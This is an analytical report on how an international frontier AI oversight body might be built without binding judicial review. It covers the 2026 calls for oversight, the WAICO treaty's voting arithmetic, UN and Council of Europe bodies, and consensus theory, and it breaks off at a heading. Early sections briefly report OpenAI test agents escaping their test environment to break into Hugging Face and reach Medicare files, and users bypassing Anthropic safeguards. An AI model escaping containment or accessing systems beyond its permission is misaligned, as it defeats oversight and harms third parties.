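# Designing an international frontier AI body without binding judicial review

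## What an international body is, and why one is proposed for frontier AI

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or committee whose members are states. A well-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not divert civilian material to weapons. In 2026, heads of government, legislators and the UN Secretary-General asked for international oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) and its development. Several of them had an organisation like the IAEA in mind. The best-known appeals give some detail about what the overseer should do, but almost none about how it would make decisions or who could overrule it.

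### Why one country's failure reaches another

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers worldwide. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted the break-in among the "clearest real-world warnings" so far of how people could lose control of AI systems.

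An incident confirmed in September more clearly crossed a national border. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not reached sensitive personal data, so the damage seems to have been slight. But the American developer was still testing the system, so rules that cover only AI products on sale in a country's own market would not have applied to it.

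Countries also depend on one another for access to frontier AI. In June the US government directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, after a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger but called the reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Users abroad lost a service because of evidence they could not examine, and Biometric Update notes that it was unclear how anyone could have reviewed the order.

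High-income countries have roughly 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Governments without a large AI industry are building AI systems into public services and critical infrastructure, but they have no say over how developers make or release them.

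None of this shows that the overseer has to be a body of states. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until the late summer of 2026, has been working on a standard-setting body that would be a public-private partnership. Gabriela Ramos objects that such a body would give companies too much influence over its finances and operation. Ramos argues in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that firms that profit from a product should not be the only ones to decide how much risk a society accepts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point at the G7 summit in June, where he asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks.

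### The parts of an intergovernmental body

States usually create a body of this kind through a founding treaty that sets out its organs, powers and voting rules. The treaty binds only the states that join it. Every member has a seat in the assembly, which meets perhaps once a year to settle the budget and general direction. A smaller council meets far more often and makes most of the working decisions. The secretariat, which is the permanent staff under a director, prepares papers, gathers information and in some bodies carries out inspections. At the IAEA these organs are the General Conference, a Board of Governors with 35 seats, and a secretariat under a Director General. Much of the bargaining over a new body tends to concern the council, because a government needs a seat there to take part in day-to-day decisions.

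These organs can issue recommendations, which members are free to ignore, or binding decisions, which members are legally obliged to carry out. In the United Nations, most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations (the budget is an exception), whereas members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The distinction concerns only legal duty. Governments have defied the Security Council, and they have fully followed many recommendations when they had other reasons to.

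The members of an international frontier AI body would be governments, not the companies that develop the AI. Even a binding decision would bind OpenAI or Anthropic only once a member government had turned it into domestic law or a licence condition, unless the treaty gave the body's own staff some power over firms. Biometric Update points out that it is still unsettled whether an international body should have its own enforcement powers or leave enforcement to national governments. It is also unsettled whether one country would accept the results of another country's safety evaluation.

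A body decides by consensus when any member can block a decision by formally objecting. Binding judicial review is a court's power to rule on a body's decisions with legal effect, for example by annulling them. Few international bodies are subject to such review, and a government that hosts leading AI developers will probably want a veto before it lets other states make decisions about those developers. It therefore makes sense to plan for a frontier AI body that decides by consensus and has no binding judicial review, whether or not that is ideal.

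### The September statement

On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 names on it at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa.

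The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) adds Japan and India to the countries missing. The statement stayed open for others to join. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the signatories were largely asking for oversight of companies in countries that had not signed.

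The leaders first called on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They named no authority that would make the testing mandatory, and a company cannot put itself under a legal duty to test. Second, they asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

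The third demand is that UN member states build on their existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene ...". Verification here means using evidence to check whether a state or developer is keeping its commitments. A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, at which extra duties begin or members must meet.

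The proposal's wording is cautious. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors, or only publishing test methods for others to use. Convening states means calling a meeting, and the leaders left open what the meeting could decide. Some coverage made the proposal sound firmer than it is. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* describes an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, but neither power is in the English text. Anews reports that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, and that comparison encouraged the stronger reading.

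The text sets out no procedures for such an institution. It contains no voting rule, does not specify whether the institution's standards would be binding, and does not mention a court, tribunal or appeal. The nearest thing to a legal check is the sentence that AI must "be developed and used in line with international law", which applies to the people who make and use AI and does not address who would review the institution. The statement also creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times notes, so all of this would be left to later negotiation. Omitting these details was probably necessary to get 22 signatures on one text.

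Critics of the statement have mostly objected that a global agreement would be too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, told journalists that such an agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He sees a loss of control over the firms, not the technology. He argues that the European Union and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

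McKee (2026) makes a related argument from institutional history. *Who Can Say No?* examined fifty older control mechanisms and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. On that record, a laboratory should first publish who can stop a project, and the independent body and the law come later. Both arguments are compatible with eventually having an international body, but they count against waiting for one before acting. Spielkamp's remedy, however, works only where the government with jurisdiction over a developer is willing to use it.

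### Later calls, and what is on the calendar

Five days after the launch, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a treaty, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. His models were the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. He acknowledged that distrust between countries competing over advanced technology is an obstacle, and he wanted to begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration of support by 23 November. They want the General Assembly to pass a resolution that starts negotiations, and they want parliamentarians to have a structured role in scrutinising the outcome. In October, about 400 scientists had added a letter to that autumn's appeals.

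Macron gathered governments and companies on 9 November for what became the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (France now among them), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil society figures. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. Although they describe the risks as "inherently global", they place oversight of safety standards with "competent national authorities".

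The Élysée's official version of the declaration, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), ends its list of urgent matters with verification, which the official Canadian version omits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

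António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the September statement on the day it was launched. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called on member states to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

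Guterres's sentence on "independent oversight" leaves the question of review open. In it, he does not specify whether the overseers would be independent of the companies, the governments, or both, how the framework would be adopted, or who could correct the overseers' mistakes. A framework also need not involve a new organisation. The Bridgetown summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, Mediafax reports, and Gill described the future framework as a help to each country in building its own ways of assessing risk. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will inherit the deadline.

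The next event is an informal plenary on responsible AI, which the General Assembly has planned for 15 December 2026. It is a discussion that will not adopt resolutions, meant to build political support before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all 193 member states, meets in May 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain, which did not sign in September, takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the post to broker a global agreement on AI. States have already founded one AI organisation by treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026.

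Governments may well be negotiating over a body before any of them has said publicly how it should make decisions. McKee proposes that anyone who builds, funds or regulates AI should be able to say who outside their organisation checks its decisions, and what those people can do when they disagree. The same test applies to an international overseer. If one member can block it and no court can correct it, what can it do, and who does it answer to?

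## How the existing intergovernmental AI bodies are built

Most existing intergovernmental AI bodies are light arrangements, such as a panel of experts, a yearly meeting or a questionnaire for companies. WAICO is more formal, with a founding treaty, a council in which members vote, and a secretariat. Its treaty is therefore the best evidence so far of which decision rules governments accept for an AI organisation.

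### What WAICO is for

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) names eight more that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was referring to 38 founding states.

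According to Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 2 of the WAICO treaty lists four purposes. The organisation is to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, widen international cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI between countries, and address the technology's risks collectively. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI, which excludes military systems however dangerous they are.

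Article 3 also lists WAICO's functions. The organisation will match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, support training, encourage open-source development, and coordinate national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It will also cooperate with other international organisations and promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. Only one of the four purposes concerns risk, and none of the functions involves checking what a developer has built.

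China's accompanying offers also make WAICO closer to a development agency than to the IAEA. Anna Sytnik, a Russian analyst who sits on an expert council on the BRICS group of large emerging economies, lists them in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a commentary on the treaty text that Russia's foreign ministry published. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 states, all of which are useful to a government with little AI industry of its own.

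The functions in Article 3 do not obviously allow WAICO to produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, although Magliveras suggests that it could. An international organisation has only the powers its members give it, and a mandate to align and coordinate normally means a power to recommend. The clearest duty a WAICO decision can place on a member is to pay its annual contribution.

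### The Council and its voting arithmetic

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council is the decision-making body under Article 6, and each member has one vote. There is no smaller board like the IAEA's, so governments did not have to bargain over seats. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The treaty does not specify the chairperson's powers, and Sytnik points out that it does not require regions to take turns as chair.

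She also notes that WAICO has no permanent, independent source of scientific advice, although it intends to help coordinate technical standards. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could add a scientific one later. Until it does, the Secretariat in Shanghai will presumably prepare most of the technical papers. Sytnik makes the fair general point that equal votes in the Council do not give members an equal part in preparing what it votes on.

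Under Article 7, the Council has a quorum when two-thirds of all members are present. Those present first try to reach consensus. If they cannot "after every effort has been exhausted", they decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20. If only 20 attend and all of them vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of 14. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, just short of two-thirds. With 38 members, the quorum rises to 26, and 18 of those 26 votes are enough for a decision. In general, about four-ninths of the membership can decide for everyone when only a quorum attends and votes. If all 38 attend and vote, a decision needs 26 votes, so 13 opponents can block it.

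These numbers are for votes in which nobody abstains. Magliveras reports no rule on abstentions in Article 7, which leaves the point to the Council's rules of procedure. The obvious model is rule 86 of the UN General Assembly's rules, under which only members that vote for or against count as "present and voting". An abstaining member would then count towards the quorum but not in calculating the majority. If 26 of 38 members attended a WAICO meeting and ten abstained, 11 of the remaining 16 could carry a decision.

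How abstentions are counted matters most while the organisation is very small. WAICO can start with three members, which would make the quorum two. Magliveras warns that a single vote in favour could then be enough, but that is true only if the other member present abstains and the Council, like the General Assembly, does not count abstentions as votes. Otherwise both must vote in favour, because one vote is less than two-thirds of two. If all three members vote, two votes are exactly two-thirds, so any two members could overrule the third.

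No WAICO member, including China, has a formal veto. This is weak evidence against the expectation that a government with leading AI developers will refuse to join any body that can outvote it. It is weak because China risks little by losing a vote in an organisation that cannot inspect Chinese companies or restrict their models, and because most of the other signatories want the training and technology it is offering. China might well have asked for a veto if the Council had been able to order a developer to stop training a model.

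### Joining, paying, leaving and disagreeing

Article 10 opens membership to every state, and the treaty gives no criteria for admission. The Council approves applications. Sytnik reports that Bangladesh has chosen to be an observer and Singapore is still considering its invitation. No country from the G7 or the European Union has signed. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed, all except India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

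WAICO allows its members to join rival groupings. Kazakhstan belongs both to WAICO and to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips against dependence on China. The United States has drafted a warning that it may exclude countries that also join a competing Chinese system. Such pressure could limit WAICO's growth, even though its admission rules are as open as they can be. China nonetheless invited the United States to join in November 2026, through its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. As a member, the United States would have one vote and could not block a decision alone.

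Under Article 9, WAICO's members pay annual contributions on an agreed scale that starts from their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services. The Council may adjust these contributions for a country's level of development and ability to pay. It may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and WAICO may earn revenue from joint projects.

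Donations to WAICO need the Council's approval and must not distort the organisation's purposes or functions. Sytnik found no cap on one donor's share of funding, no compulsory public register of income and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. With the Council's approval, an AI developer could therefore become a major funder of the organisation that coordinates standards for its industry. This may be tolerable for an organisation that mainly arranges training, but an overseer of frontier AI would need stricter rules.

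A member can leave WAICO under Article 17 by giving at least one year's written notice. It still owes whatever it owed before leaving, including unpaid contributions. A government that dislikes how the Council is voting can therefore leave in about a year with few consequences.

Sytnik reports that the treaty calls for members to settle disagreements through consultation and does not provide for compulsory arbitration. If consultation fails, neither side can take the other to a tribunal under the treaty. A member that believes the Council has exceeded its powers can argue its case in the Council and vote against the decision, and then comply, refuse, or withdraw.

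### Whether WAICO is in force

Signing the WAICO treaty does not by itself make a state a member, although governments and newspapers speak of 38 founding members. Each state must also formally consent, usually by ratifying the treaty at home and notifying the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official records. WAICO's depositary is China. Under Article 15, the treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect.

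The Standing Committee of China's legislature voted on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces the one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and that the organisation was still being set up, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the treaty on or shortly before 18 November and told the Russian foreign ministry to notify China, Kazakov (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification.

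One Russian report, Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November 2026 as the date the treaty takes effect. The Russian government's decree takes effect the same day, so the outlet probably applied the decree's date to the treaty. China and Russia have approved the treaty, but it needs a third approval before it is in force for anyone. WAICO's entry into force is therefore unconfirmed as of early December 2026.

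The order of ratification could matter. If a third state joined China and Russia now, those two could outvote it on any decision, including when the Council adopts its rules of procedure and financial regulations. Governments that ratified later would need consensus or a two-thirds majority to change those rules. Magliveras calls a WAICO of three a danger to the whole purpose of founding an international organisation. The risk is greatest in the first few months and shrinks quickly if many signatories ratify together.

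### The UN Panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set up two AI bodies through resolution 79/325 of August 2025, without a treaty. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. The panel deals only with non-military AI and publishes an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

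The General Assembly appointed the Panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States could not block the appointments because no state has a veto in the Assembly. But the Panel has no powers that threaten the United States. It could call the Hugging Face break-in a serious warning, but it cannot make OpenAI hand over the records of what its agents did.

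The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, first held in July 2026. The two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, so governments do not have to agree on a text or vote on one. This makes it easy for rivals to attend, but also means that sessions end without commitments.

Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation. They cannot impose it themselves, but the Panel's findings might help to persuade the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations. Magliveras also wrote that nobody was discussing a treaty, but Singapore's foreign minister then proposed one in September.

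### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States and several other countries outside Europe helped draft it. Unlike the UN bodies, the convention would legally require the states that ratify it to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

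The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Magliveras, writing some time after the July signing in Shanghai, found that no state had ratified it and fewer than half of the eligible states had signed. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join, in a package that includes its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). One country, Georgia, has signed both this convention and the WAICO treaty.

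Once in force, the convention will have a Conference of the Parties, a periodic meeting of the states bound by it. Each party must report to the Conference on what it has done to carry out its duties, first within two years of joining and then at intervals. The Conference can make recommendations and discuss how to interpret the text. It adopts its rules of procedure by consensus and has no inspectors. Under Article 29, states in a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference. They can agree to go to court, but the article does not let one side force the other to.

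The convention's scope is a bigger limitation for frontier AI. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a government that wanted to apply the convention to a similar incident would first have to show that the testing could have interfered with one of these. Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations to private companies not acting for a public authority or to address the risks through other measures.

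### Evaluators, company reports and a bilateral channel

National AI safety institutes are government teams that test advanced models and study their risks. An international network of these institutes formed in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network is based on a shared mission statement, not a treaty, and works by agreement among the institutes.

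In joint exercises, the institutes have run the same tests on the same models and compared the results, for example across languages, to find out whether evaluators in different countries reach the same answer. This matters for any future agreement, because one government can hardly rely on another's test results if the tests are unreliable. The network does not license models, and a poor result in a joint exercise has no legal consequence. Some members, notably the British institute, test frontier models before release, using access that developers have agreed to give and can usually narrow or end.

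The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, collects reports from the companies directly. In 2023 the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI after talks known as the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code. Developers fill in a common questionnaire on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the first round.

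The common format lets outsiders compare companies and notice when a practice changes. But each developer describes its own conduct, and the OECD does not visit laboratories or test the models to confirm the answers. A company can also decline to report. A company that gives a false answer or none risks mainly embarrassment, and only if someone notices.

In September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments said the next exchange would take place by November, when Trump was due in Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

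This dialogue has no organisation behind it. Each side can decline a proposal, and neither has a right to inspect the other's laboratories or bring a complaint to a third party. But it does include the two governments with jurisdiction over most frontier developers, while neither WAICO nor the institutes' network includes both. In an emergency, a quick warning through the incident channel could be more useful than a resolution with a hundred votes, provided the government concerned knows what has happened and is willing to share it.

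| Body | Members | Decision rule | Binding force | Verification power | Dispute clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories; China and Russia have approved the treaty | Consensus, then two-thirds of members present and voting | Treaty duties such as contributions; no evident power to regulate AI | None | Consultation; no compulsory arbitration |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Experts agree on reports | None | None; assesses available evidence | None |
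| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN member states | No negotiated decisions; co-chairs' summary | None | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | No ratifications on Magliveras's 2026 count | Consensus for the Conference's rules of procedure | Binding on parties once in force | Reports by the parties; no inspections | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members | Agreement among institutes | None | None of its own; some institutes test by consent | None |
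| OECD reporting framework | Developers that volunteer | No decisions on individual developers | None | None; companies report on themselves | None |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Agreement of both | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### Who can inspect or restrain a developer

None of these bodies can enter a frontier developer's premises without consent, demand access to an unreleased model, or order a company to stop training a model or to withdraw one. Those powers lie with national governments. The American order against Anthropic in June took effect worldwide, and no international body helped issue or review it.

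The European Union is a partial exception, although it is much more than an intergovernmental body. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. The European Commission can demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models, require them to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. A developer can challenge these decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can annul them and cancel or reduce a fine.

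## Deciding by consensus

The European Commission can restrict a model without the agreement of every EU government. An international body that decides by consensus would need all its members, including the governments that host the developers, to at least not object. How much it could do would depend on what counts as an objection under its rules and what happens when members fail to agree.

### What counts as consensus

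The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. The World Trade Organization (WTO) also requires the objecting member to be present at the meeting. A decision therefore stands even if a government that dislikes it stays silent and reads out its reservations afterwards.

Unanimity normally requires every member to vote in favour, while consensus requires only that nobody objects. The difference is smaller where abstentions do not prevent unanimity, as in the EU's Council. Journalists often use the two words interchangeably. Deutschlandfunk's *OSZE-Konferenz einigt sich nicht auf neuen Vorsitz* (2026), for example, describes the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) as deciding by unanimity, although it decides by consensus. Any government can block a decision under either rule. Consensus mainly helps lukewarm governments,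 because they can let a decision pass without voting for it.

Under a silence procedure, the chair circulates a text with a deadline, and the text is adopted if no member objects by then. The UN General Assembly used this procedure in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting in person, and gave members at least 72 hours to object. The procedure is quick and suits routine business, but a mission with only three diplomats may miss the deadline on a text it would have opposed.

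Consensus minus one leaves out the member whose conduct is at issue, so that a government cannot block a decision about itself. With a voting fallback, members try for consensus and vote if they fail, as in WAICO's Council. The fallback changes the bargaining even when nobody uses it. A member that knows it can lose a vote has a reason to settle for a few changes to the text. (Reverse consensus, which trade disputes made famous, turns the burden round: a decision stands unless every member agrees to reject it.)

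The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses tacit acceptance for most technical amendments to its main safety treaty. Under the 1960 version of that treaty, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments were slow to do the paperwork, and none of the amendments they adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force that way. Under the 1974 version, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, which then takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. If fewer object, the amendment binds every party except the objectors.

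Tacit acceptance works well for ships partly because a government that opts out gains little. Its ships still have to call at foreign ports, where inspectors apply the new standard. An AI developer whose government had opted out could also face testing requirements in its export markets. But it could still train and test a dangerous model at home, and that might cause harm before the product reaches a market.

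### How blocking grows with membership

If each member objects to a proposal with probability q, independently of the others, then each member lets it through with probability 1 − q, and all n members let it through with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Members | q = 0.5% | q = 2% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 82% | 60% |
| 29 (WAICO's first signatories) | 86% | 56% | 23% |
| 57 (the OSCE) | 75% | 32% | 5% |
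| 128 (the UN convention on conventional weapons) | 53% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 193 (the United Nations) | 38% | 2% | below 0.01% |

Even if each of 193 governments accepted 98 proposals out of 100, together they would adopt only about one in fifty by consensus, assuming they object independently. At that rate of objection, every 34 additional members roughly halve the chance of a decision.

Governments do not decide independently, however. Allies consult each other, and members of a regional group often take a common position. If the 193 members formed ten blocs that always acted together, and each bloc objected 2% of the time, the chance of adoption would go back up to 82%. Objections can also overlap less than they would by chance. In the extreme case, where no two members ever object to the same proposal, the chance of adoption is 1 − nq, or zero once nq reaches 1. For 29 members at q = 2%, the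 chance can be anywhere between 42% and 98%, depending on how much the objections overlap.

Counting the governments that object openly does not settle the matter either, because once one objects, others that agree can stay silent. During the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, a diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. According to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, answered that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. If he was right, another country might have objected even if a concession had satisfied Russia.

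The formula also treats the proposal as fixed, whereas negotiators rewrite it until the objections stop. This makes adoption more likely and the text weaker. Suppose rules are scored from 0 (no new rule) to 1 (the strictest rule on offer), and the strictest rule each government would accept is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. Under consensus, the most reluctant government sets the limit. The expected value of the lowest of n such limits is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.09 for 10 members, 0.03 for 29 and 0.005 for 193. If only two-thirds of the members had to accept the rule, the expected value would be around 0.33, however large the membership. In this simple model, a large consensus body nearly always agrees on a rule, but the rule is very weak.

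Package deals can produce stricter rules, since a reluctant government may accept one in return for money, technology or a concession elsewhere. They also give governments a reason to object to proposals they do not mind, in order to win something in return. The UN General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, a far higher share than the 2% in the table. But many of those resolutions commit governments to little, and all the delegates know that the majority could call a vote.

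### What a veto protects and what it costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard explanation for why governments sometimes choose consensus despite these drawbacks. They took the position of a group member who has to choose a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up.

That member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses she expects from decisions that others make against her will. They fall as the number of members who must agree, k, rises, and they reach zero when everyone must agree, because she can then block anything that harms her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with k, and steeply as k approaches the full membership, because the last few members can hold out for concessions, knowing that the others cannot proceed without them. The best rule sets k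 where the sum of the two costs is lowest.

One organisation should therefore not use the same rule for every decision. A government outvoted on the format of incident reports only has to change a form, but if it is outvoted on an order to halt a training run, its leading company could lose billions and its military might lose an advantage. On Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, it would be sensible to decide report formats by majority and to expect the host governments to demand a veto over orders to halt training.

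Douglas Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) disputes the claim that external costs disappear under unanimity. A group that fails to decide keeps the existing state of affairs, to which some members may never have consented. If an AI agent from another country breaks into a hospital's network, the patients suffer a harm that no decision of the body imposed on them. A veto over safety rules protects the government hosting the developer and leaves the hospital's government exposed. Buchanan and Tullock could reply that the exposed governments are free to offer compensation for a stricter rule. Such payments are sometimes worth making, but they reward whoever can threaten the most harm.

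Buchanan and Tullock also assumed that members choose the rule without knowing whom it will hurt, which fits frontier AI badly. The United States and China know that most of the body's difficult decisions would concern their companies, so they would ask for a veto even if the average member were better off without one. A small state might want majority voting but have nothing to offer in exchange. Buchanan and Tullock's argument is still useful for separating decisions by what is at stake, but it does not show that governments will end up with the rule that minimizes total costs.

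### Who gets their way when nobody objects

Formally, a consensus rule gives Dominica the same power to block as the United States. Richard Steinberg, an American scholar of law and politics, argued in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) that in trade talks this equality was mostly a façade. He found that the rule constrained the opening of a negotiating round, because poor countries could refuse an agenda that offered them nothing, but that economic weight determined the outcome at the closing stage.

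Steinberg's main example is the end of the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO in the 1990s. The United States and the European Community put all the agreements into one package, including rules on intellectual property that many developing countries disliked. They then withdrew from the old trade agreement and joined the new one. A country that refused the package would have lost guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets, so nobody had to outvote it. He thought that powerful states preferred this to open weighted voting because consensus gave the result more legitimacy, and because they learned from the discussions what weaker countries would tolerate.

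Later trade talks count against the stronger versions of this argument. WTO members opened a new round at Doha in 2001 and never completed it, although the United States and the EU wanted an agreement for much of that time. In July 2014 India held up a finished deal on customs procedures until it got assurances about its food stockpiles. India is a large country, but it could not have done this in 1994 with so little risk. Another objection is that big markets bring influence under any voting rule. In the International Monetary Fund, which weights votes openly, the United States alone can block the most important decisions. Poor countries might well do worse under such a system than under consensus. Steinberg's observation that consensus conceals power still holds, but it is not by itself a reason to prefer another rule.

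In March 2026, for example, the OSCE's members agreed on a budget after years of deadlock. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026), drawing on diplomatic sources quoted by Reuters, reports that the United States had threatened to leave unless the others cut spending drastically and returned to what it regarded as core tasks. The budget they then adopted without objection was about 10% below that of 2021 and eliminated more than 100 of roughly 2,000 jobs. Few governments would have rewritten the budget to keep a small member that made the same threat.

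In frontier AI, the comparable threat would be to withhold chips, cloud computing or access to models. The American order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June suggests the threat would be credible. A frontier AI body that reaches consensus on a standard may simply have adopted the American or Chinese one.

### Cancún: a chair who overrode an objection

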